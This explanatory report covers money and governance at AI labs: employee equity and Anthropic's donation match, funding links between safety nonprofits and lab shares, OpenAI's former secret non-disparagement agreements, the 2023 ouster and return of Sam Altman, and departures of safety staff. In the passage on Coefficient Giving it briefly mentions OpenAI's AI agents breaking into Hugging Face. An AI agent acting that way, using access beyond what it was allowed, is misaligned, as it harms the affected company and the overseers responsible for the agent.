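
### Can rich employees afford to object?

Wealth may make staff more independent. Someone who has already sold $2 million of shares can pay her mortgage without her employer, so she can resign or speak publicly at much less risk than a person living on a salary. Unvested equity has the opposite effect. In June 2026, about half the value of Anthropic's options was still unvested, so many employees who were already rich had a comparable fortune to lose by leaving.

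A few people have given up equity or been ready to. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, although he expected refusing to cost him most of his family's wealth, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his equity had vested. Money therefore doesn't decide everyone's behavior, but we can't tell from these cases how many others had similar doubts and stayed, since those people have mostly kept quiet.

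### Anthropic's donation match

Anthropic also matches staff donations of equity. It donates one share for each share given by employees whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024, and three for each share given by those with earlier offer letters, according to Protos. Early job adverts offered the match on up to half of an employee's equity grant.

Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense in the third quarter of 2026 to match shares that staff had donated in August, and settled it in October with about 28 million non-voting shares. The expense was nearly as large as all the stock-based pay it had recorded in the first half of the year. It has set aside more than 550 million further shares, roughly 3% of the company, for pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which cites TechCrunch. The other shareholders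 bear the cost because each will own a slightly smaller fraction of the company. Weinberg drew attention to this before the listing, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that the company might add $53 billion. If both figures are right, roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the 3-to-1 rate.

The seven co-founders have made a larger pledge, to give away 80% of their personal Anthropic equity, a share worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They would still keep about $4 billion each on average.

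Giving shares away reduces what a person stands to lose from a delay. In Amodei's case, the loss would fall from $800 million to about $160 million. But people who care where the money goes still have an interest in the share price. Suppose the employee with 100,000 shares pledges half of them at the 3-to-1 rate. If a delay cuts the price by 5%, she loses $185,000 on the half she keeps, and her charities lose $740,000 on the 200,000 shares they are due. If she thinks that money would save lives, she has an unselfish reason to hope the delay is unnecessary, which she may find harder to distrust than a selfish one.

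Anthropic has similarly tied its giving to its valuation. Its Public Benefit Fund received 5% of the company's shares, and that stake may grow by two percentage points each time the valuation passes another threshold. The next threshold is about $124.50 a share.

### Do safety groups depend on Anthropic's money?

Much of this money may go to organisations that assess AI companies. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Karnofsky, who led work on the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that staff "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company from outside. The policy bars reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic. An evaluator that relies on donated Anthropic shares might own none when it writes its report, but a damaging report could still reduce the value of its next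 donation.

Critics also expect donors to favor groups that make the company look responsible. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, has accused the grantmaker Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Karnofsky co-founded that grantmaker under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy. (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, as its article discloses.)

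The writer Kevin Bass claims that METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, already relies indirectly on Anthropic stock held by a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the claim without verifying it. Forbes put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which could be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, but Bass's complaint is about who pays the evaluators. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said the shares did not go to his organisation.

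The concern extends beyond Anthropic. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic both go public. Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the labs is coming to depend on their valuations.

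METR told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it is stricter in practice. It does use free access to the labs' models for testing. Its rule still allows donations from ordinary employees and from foundations that own lab shares. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs, and several other safety nonprofits had no published policy on donations from lab staff when Transformer looked in March 2026. The lock-up also stops many Anthropic employees from giving away most of their shares until spring 2027, so these nonprofits have a little time to write a policy.

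## How did exit agreements keep former staff quiet?

Until May 2024, OpenAI claimed the power to take away former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. It used this power to get departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. The promise was itself secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were quiet because they were content or because they had signed.

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described the arrangement on 17 May, the week that two leaders of OpenAI's safety research resigned. Five days later, Piper published a second Vox article based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

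### What OpenAI asked people to sign

OpenAI sent departing staff a general release, a contract in which a person gives up legal claims against an employer. Companies often ask for one in exchange for severance pay, which the employee would not otherwise receive. OpenAI offered only the equity that staff had already earned.

The release also contained two promises that had little to do with legal claims. The first was a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise OpenAI. The second was not to reveal that agreement or even acknowledge that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

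These terms went well beyond protecting trade secrets, barring former employees from criticising OpenAI even on the basis of public information. Piper's example, which Whistleblower Network News quotes, was that a former employee could not tell a friend that OpenAI's latest research paper was poor.

OpenAI's equity documents gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week, OpenAI replied that it required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative answered that not signing could affect their equity and that "we're just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

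Most departing staff signed the agreements. One person who refused hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his equity and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed.

### Why exclusion from share sales mattered

OpenAI was private, so most former staff could realistically sell their equity only in a tender offer. The equity documents gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part.

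Suppose an employee left OpenAI in spring 2024 with equity worth $2 million on paper and refused to sign the exit agreement. If OpenAI had carried out its threat to exclude her from share sales, she would have missed the sale to SoftBank that December and the $6.6 billion sale in October 2025. She would now be waiting for a stock-market listing that may come in 2027. She would still own all her vested equity, and OpenAI could truthfully say it had never taken any from anyone.

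OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell their equity at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. OpenAI didn't mention how much they could sell. CNBC reported in June 2024 that in at least two earlier tender offers, former staff could sell at most $2 million of equity, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI then said it would treat the two groups equally.

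### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He declined to sign the exit papers.

Kokotajlo estimated that the equity he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. TIME puts the equity's value at about $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say or whether the sacrifice had been worth it. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so refusing the exit papers left him free to give his opinions but not to disclose OpenAI's secrets.

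Early reports said Kokotajlo had lost his equity. OpenAI then said it had never taken vested equity, even from people who had refused to sign, and promised former staff in writing that it never would. By that account, Kokotajlo kept his. He could not have counted on this when he refused to sign, because OpenAI made the promise only after his case and the exit papers had become public.

### What the executives knew

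Sam Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have been in its documents. He also wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and that he should have known.

No former employee appears to have publicly contradicted the first claim, but it is a weak defence because a company does not need to carry out a threat that nearly everyone gives in to.

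Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a fuller account in a message leaked to Vox. He wrote that the provision dated from 2019, that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for how long it had lasted. But Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated in one plain sentence that departing staff had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disparagement agreements, including one as late as 29 April 2024, around the time that, by Kwon's account, the team noticed the problem.

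Altman's signature was on the 10 April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that held staff equity. They contained the 60-day rule and the discretion over tender offers, as well as a clause that let OpenAI cut a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. When Vox asked how these terms could have been included without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. They show that he had the chance to know, but chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, and he may not have read this one closely. Kwon's signature is harder to explain this way, since his letter was short and dealt with exactly this subject.

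In a court declaration in April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the practice and how involved he was, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, and his declaration accompanied a brief by former staff in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In 2026 the jury in that case found that Musk had sued too late, and it did not consider the merits (National Law Review, *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation*, 2026), so the verdict doesn't settle whether Markov was right.

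### How OpenAI released people

Within a week of the first article, OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and began writing to former employees. It promised not to cancel their vested equity. It also promised not to enforce their non-disparagement agreements, except for mutual ones, in which OpenAI had agreed not to criticise the employee either. Outsiders don't know how many people had a mutual agreement.

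Some critics were not satisfied. A letter saying a company won't enforce a contract may be weaker than a new contract signed by both sides, and the first letters did not mention tender offers. Altman used firmer language that August, saying OpenAI had "voided" both the non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity, as Press Herald (2024) reported.

### The complaint to the SEC

By then, one or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. In a letter dated 1 July 2024, they asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted staff from speaking out about the risks of its technology, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that the agreements made no exception for reports to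 the SEC, required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff give up the rewards the law offers to whistleblowers.

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. OpenAI could not defend itself just by showing that it had never enforced the terms. In 2015, in its first case under the rule, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement, although it knew of nobody the statement had stopped from contacting it. But the rule protects only people who talk to the SEC, so a former employee who wanted to criticise OpenAI in a newspaper would have needed some other protection.

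Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to Altman on 1 August asking for copies of the revised agreements, records of every request by OpenAI staff since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations. Grassley's staff had already asked for documents twice in July without receiving any. OpenAI replied publicly that its whistleblower policy protected the right to go to any government agency.

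The SEC has announced no action against OpenAI over the agreements. It may have investigated them, though, since it usually keeps investigations confidential and can close one without saying so. The SEC still enforces the rule, and in May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

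### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in a public forum post in July 2024, after another user alleged that the company also had secret agreements. He wrote that Anthropic had included the terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said it had begun removing them from its standard agreements in June, shortly after the OpenAI story broke.

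McCandlish said that anyone who had signed an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher who had moved to Google DeepMind, disputed the word "unclear". He replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention that it existed, but that Anthropic had since released him from it.

This practice was milder than OpenAI's. Someone who refused Anthropic's terms lost severance they had not yet earned, while someone who refused OpenAI's risked several years of pay. Most people who resigned would never have seen Anthropic's clause, because people who resign don't usually get severance. But a secret promise like Nanda's had the same effect on outsiders whichever company it was made to, because they could not know why the former employee was quiet.

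In October 2024, Anthropic added a commitment on non-disparagement clauses to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. Any such clause it offered would have to leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose the clause itself. Anthropic could still, for example, pay a departing manager not to criticise its treatment of staff.

### Exit terms in 2025 and 2026

None of the five labs appears to publish its current exit agreements in full, so most of what outsiders know comes from company statements, leaks and the behaviour of people who leave.

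OpenAI's position has not changed since it announced it in 2024. Its promise covered "standard" paperwork, so it may not apply to individually negotiated deals. OpenAI replaced its old profit units with restricted stock units in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The full terms of the new awards are not public.

Former OpenAI staff now criticise the company openly. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, and within about a week they had posted a letter to its safety leadership and disputed its reasons for dismissing them, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported. One of them, Mikita Balesni, also described what OpenAI had told him in his exit call. Under the old terms, all three would have put their vested equity at risk by speaking out. Their openness suggests that they had not promised to keep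 quiet, though they may have been offered such terms and refused.

Confidentiality is probably the more important limit now. OpenAI said it dismissed the three employees for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. A former employee may be free to call a launch reckless but unable to reveal the test results that would prove it, unless a whistleblower law protects the disclosure.

Former OpenAI staff also still depend on the company for chances to sell their equity. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) describes a former researcher with $700,000 of OpenAI equity that he considers overvalued. This dependence doesn't silence everyone. Jacob Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. According to Mills, he had no vested Anthropic equity to lose because he left after four months.

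SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has had terms like OpenAI's old ones. TechCrunch reported in March 2024 that SpaceX could exclude people from tender offers for dishonesty or breaking company policies, and could buy back shares for $0 from anyone it fired for cause. SpaceX has since gone public, so staff who hold its shares no longer need a tender offer to sell them. It is not publicly known whether xAI asks departing staff not to criticise it.

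Meta has publicly enforced a non-disparagement promise. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who left in 2017, published a critical memoir in March 2025, and Meta argued that the book broke her severance agreement. An arbitrator temporarily barred her from promoting it. She had not worked in Meta's AI teams, and her contract was years old, so the case doesn't show what Meta's AI researchers sign today.

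The known restrictions at Google DeepMind limit where people can work next. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of DeepMind's British staff had contracts that stopped them from joining a competitor for up to a year, during which DeepMind continued to pay them.

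## What did the removal of Sam Altman show about who controls a lab?

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within three days, nearly all of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave. A day later, the directors agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had dismissed him lost their seats.

The board had strong formal power. Its directors governed both the nonprofit and the for-profit subsidiary, so no shareholder could outvote or replace them. Of the six directors, Altman, Greg Brockman (the president, who chaired the board) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at the company. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo (who runs the question-and-answer site Quora), Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Helen Toner (from a research centre at Georgetown University). When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023)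 said that the independent directors held no equity in the company. Unlike the staff, they therefore stood to lose no money by dismissing Altman.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors removed Altman from his job and the board. They wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as an employee. He resigned that day, and three more people left after him, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

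Executives then told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that letting this happen would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified in 2025 that Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The staff letter attributed the same remark to the board. Toner had a point, because the directors' duty was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, whether or not the company survived. But staff could reasonably conclude that the directors, who held no equity, were willing to let everyone else's become worthless.

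That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. He wasn't sure which side had approached the other first. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

Murati tried to bring Altman back. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Hours later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group.

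The staff letter began circulating on Monday. The signatories wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and that Microsoft had assured staff of jobs for everyone, Data Center Dynamics reported. About 500 people signed at first and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives the total at the end of the day as 747 out of 770, or 97%. The Associated Press (2023) obtained a copy and found that a majority of the staff had signed, but could not confirm that every signature was an employee's. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

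On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair of a new three-member board, alongside Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. The staff had suggested Taylor in their letter. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, according to the messages that Altman and Taylor sent to staff when Altman formally returned on 29 November. Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost any employees.

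### Why did nearly everyone sign?

Staff had a lot of money at stake that week. They were waiting to sell shares in a tender offer at a reported valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times OpenAI's $29 billion valuation at the start of the year. If the sale fell through and the valuation dropped back to $29 billion, an employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the tender price would have about $340,000. If the company collapsed, her shares would be worth nothing. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

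But the sale can't be the whole explanation, because many signers may have had nothing to sell. If OpenAI planned the same two-year holding rule as in its 2024 tender, anyone who had joined since late 2021 was excluded. Most of those recruits must have signed, since only 23 people didn't. The recruits did, however, have unvested equity to lose.

Leaving would also have been a financial risk, because OpenAI could still exclude former staff from share sales. Microsoft said it would match OpenAI staff's pay, but they could not be sure it would make up for lost equity. Staff stood to gain most if the threat to leave worked and nobody had to quit.

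Loyalty to Altman clearly mattered to some people. Friday's resignations are better evidence of it than the letter, because Brockman, Pachocki and the others left before Microsoft had offered anybody a job. They were also unusually close to the leadership, and most of the other signatories can't have known Altman nearly as well.

The list of signatures grew so quickly that peer pressure probably played a part. The first people to sign took a risk, but by Monday afternoon it was riskier not to. An employee who agreed with the board could see that OpenAI would hardly be worth staying at without 700 of her colleagues, and that they might notice if her name was missing. In December 2023, Business Insider reported, citing unnamed staff, that some had felt pressure to sign and that few wanted to work at Microsoft. The 97% who signed is therefore a poor measure of how many employees trusted Altman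 or would really have left.

The directors made all this worse by not explaining themselves. They had a 52-page memo of evidence from Sutskever but showed staff none of it. Even Shear, whom they had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Staff had to weigh an obvious threat to their jobs and savings against an accusation with no details. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which may be why the directors prepared so little for the staff's reaction.

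Few employees were indifferent to Altman's removal, probably because they had money at stake, and peer pressure probably explains why almost nobody refused to sign the letter demanding his return. But I doubt that either would have been enough to get so many signatures if the directors had published one convincing example of his dishonesty on the Friday they fired him. Some employees would still have signed to protect their equity, but others would have had a reason to hesitate.

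Sutskever's change of mind doesn't fit the financial explanation very well. He testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity. At the 2026 trial, he said he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

### What the directors and Altman say happened

Most of the sworn evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who helped found and fund the company, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose. Lawyers questioned Sutskever in October 2025, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

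In 2023, at the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

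Murati supplied most of the memo's screenshots, and so much of the case against Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever had talked with her about removing Altman "for a long time". Yet she spent her weekend in charge trying to reinstate him. She may have thought both that he was dishonest and that the company could not survive without him.

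Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that senior leaders had told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". In video testimony for the trial, Toner said that the removal had no single cause. She described a pattern in Altman's behaviour that concerned his honesty and his resistance to board oversight.

Altman and Toner were in conflict before the dismissal. In October 2023 she published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported removing her from the board. Altman apologised in March 2024 for how he had handled a disagreement with a former director. Sutskever also wanted Altman gone, although he had sided with him over the paper. Someone sympathetic to Altman could see the dismissal as the end of a boardroom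 feud, but that would not explain Sutskever's position.

Altman rejected the accusations at the trial, where he testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer put the former directors' criticisms to Altman, he mostly asked to be shown the specific testimony or said that he wasn't aware of them. These answers are weak evidence either way, since a careful witness might give them whether or not the criticisms were true.

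### The law firm's review

As part of the settlement, the new board commissioned an outside review from the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had the right to remove him, but that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to answer. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

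Both sides can find support in these findings. WilmerHale concluded that the directors' public statement had accurately given their reasons, so they had not used candour as a pretext. OODA Loop (2024) reported that Taylor told reporters the directors had acted in good faith. But in the summary OpenAI did not say whether Altman had misled anyone, which was the point in dispute.

OpenAI has not published the full report, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. They were in an awkward position from the start, because a damning report would have reopened the crisis they had joined to end. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Altman rejoined the board after the review finished.

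### What the witnesses knew at first hand

Testimony about Altman can be hearsay even when given under oath. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked several claims in his memo with the people involved, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The table compares four of the more specific claims about Altman.

| Claim | Who made it | How they knew |
|---|---|---|
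| He falsely told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review | Murati, under oath; Sutskever, in his memo | Murati heard it from Altman. Sutskever relied on Murati. |
| He told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever, in his memo and under oath | Sutskever was one of the two. |
| He launched ChatGPT without properly informing the board | Toner, in a 2024 podcast; Shivon Zilis, under oath | Both were directors at the time. |
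| The start-up investor Y Combinator, which he used to run, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Sutskever, in his memo | Murati passed on what another executive had told her. |

The Y Combinator claim is the weakest. Paul Graham, who co-founded the firm, has publicly denied that it fired Altman.

Murati's claim is the most relevant to safety. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had agreed that a new model could bypass the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever's memo describes what seems to be the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo, although he didn't know whether the model eventually went through the review.

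If Murati is right, WilmerHale's finding that the directors did not remove Altman over safety concerns is true in a narrow sense. They may not have thought GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, but a board that doesn't test models itself depends on honest reports from its chief executive. A chief executive who misleads colleagues about one safety review could also mislead directors about the next.

Zilis' testimony supports Toner's on ChatGPT. She said the board had been extremely concerned that the launch went ahead without adequate communication, according to Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*. Zilis is an executive at Musk's companies and the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly a neutral witness. Murati now runs a competing start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned.

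Sutskever has a competing company too, but he still owns OpenAI equity, which has risen in value since he left. He thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His testimony is a little more credible because it could have hurt him financially.

### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, the jury found that Musk had sued too late (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). All nine jurors agreed that he had missed a three-year deadline, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had said during the trial that the case came down to whom the jurors would believe, but this finding meant they did not have to decide that. Their verdict was only advisory. Gonzalez Rogers adopted it, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it.

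Musk had asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to undo OpenAI's restructuring. A win could have given a judge the final say over who ran the company. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline (The Decoder, 2026). They made no finding on whether Altman was honest, whether the board was right to dismiss him, or whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

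Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal. He could not do so straight away, because other parts of the case, including his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims, were still open. On 19 May his lawyers asked for an early final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal them separately. By mid-August the court had not ruled on that request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. (The appeal against OpenAI that MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported in July belongs to a different lawsuit.)

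### Why the staff could overrule the board

In 2023, OpenAI's directors reversed their own decision to remove Sam Altman, which no court or shareholder had overturned. They did so because the company they legally controlled would have been worth very little without its staff.

One researcher who threatens to resign has little power over a board. OpenAI's staff had much more because the letter showed them how many others might leave too, and because Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but the staff's threat was credible largely because of it. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to its technology, so the staff could have carried on with similar work there. Without the offer, 747 people would have had to look for separate jobs or raise billions of dollars for a new lab.

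The directors still had some bargaining power because only they could legally appoint their successors. Altman's supporters had to negotiate with them, and the directors kept D'Angelo on the board, kept Altman off it for almost four months, and secured the outside review.

The directors who removed Altman might have kept more control if they had won over senior staff and Microsoft beforehand. But that would have meant telling people who might warn Altman, and Sutskever believed that Altman would then have stopped them. Secrecy let them dismiss him but left them with almost no allies when they needed to defend the decision. A board in that position would do better to finish an investigation first, find a successor who is willing to stay, and have evidence ready to publish on the day of the dismissal.

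Other labs' boards could face the same problem, including the one that Anthropic's trust helps to elect. OpenAI had only 770 employees in 2023. Few companies could hire the several thousand who now work at OpenAI or Anthropic, so a threat by the whole staff to leave would be less believable today. But a rival might need only the few dozen people who know how to train the next model.

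## Why have safety staff left OpenAI or been dismissed?

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. (Alignment means getting AI systems to act in line with human goals.) OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

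### The promise of 20%

Alignment researchers need computing power because much of their work is training and testing models. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team's share never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

Those people also said that OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%. If it had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team might have expected 20 units every year, or 20 in total at five a year, or one or two a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise when it closed the team.

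In August 2024 Altman described the commitment as devoting at least 20% of computing power to safety work across the entire company. This version is easier to meet because it can include work on the safety of current products. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures showing whether it has met either version.

Leike explained his resignation on X on 17 May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done, because the work of controlling AI systems was urgent (Fast Company Middle East, *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring 'safety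 culture'*). Altman agreed in a reply that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

Leike's account is good evidence about his team's computing power, since he knew what the team had asked for and what it got. Fortune's report supports his account but may not be fully independent, because its unnamed sources may have been his former colleagues. Leike joined Anthropic later that month. Sutskever made no similar complaint when he left, and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI).

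### Who left afterwards, and why

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, told Fortune (2024) in August that the number of OpenAI staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He suspected that most of those who had left shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks, and said that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was suitable to publish.

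Two people who left that autumn gave reasons similar to his. Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI, left mainly because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for AGI. OpenAI disbanded his team. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, did not announce his departure until January 2025. In posts that Fortune (2025) covered, he said that the pace of development terrified him and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble.

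Others gave reasons that had little to do with OpenAI's safety record. John Schulman, a co-founder who took over alignment work after Leike, left for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI продовжує трясти*. In November 2024, Lilian Weng, who led safety systems, wrote that after seven years she was ready for something new.

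OpenAI twice changed the head of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, without announcing either change. It moved Aleksander Mądry to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to become an "intern" on a healthcare team, because he missed writing code. OpenAI told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that it had spread preparedness work across several teams and put their governance under one internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. This structure makes it harder for outsiders to see who is responsible, though it may be a reasonable way to organise the work.

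In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its small Mission Alignment team, which explained the company's mission to staff and the public, and made its leader chief futurist. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned that month over advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could be used to manipulate people. She was objecting to a business model rather than to the danger of losing control of AI, but Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) grouped her with people who left Anthropic and xAI the same week as evidence that staff responsible for AI safety were leaving over ethical concerns.

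Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI and was not on its safety staff, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She said OpenAI had announced the deal before defining limits on domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, according to daily.dev. Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* reported that she also wrote that she had deep respect for Altman and the team.

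In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who had opposed plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. The company denied that her dismissal was related to issues she had raised.

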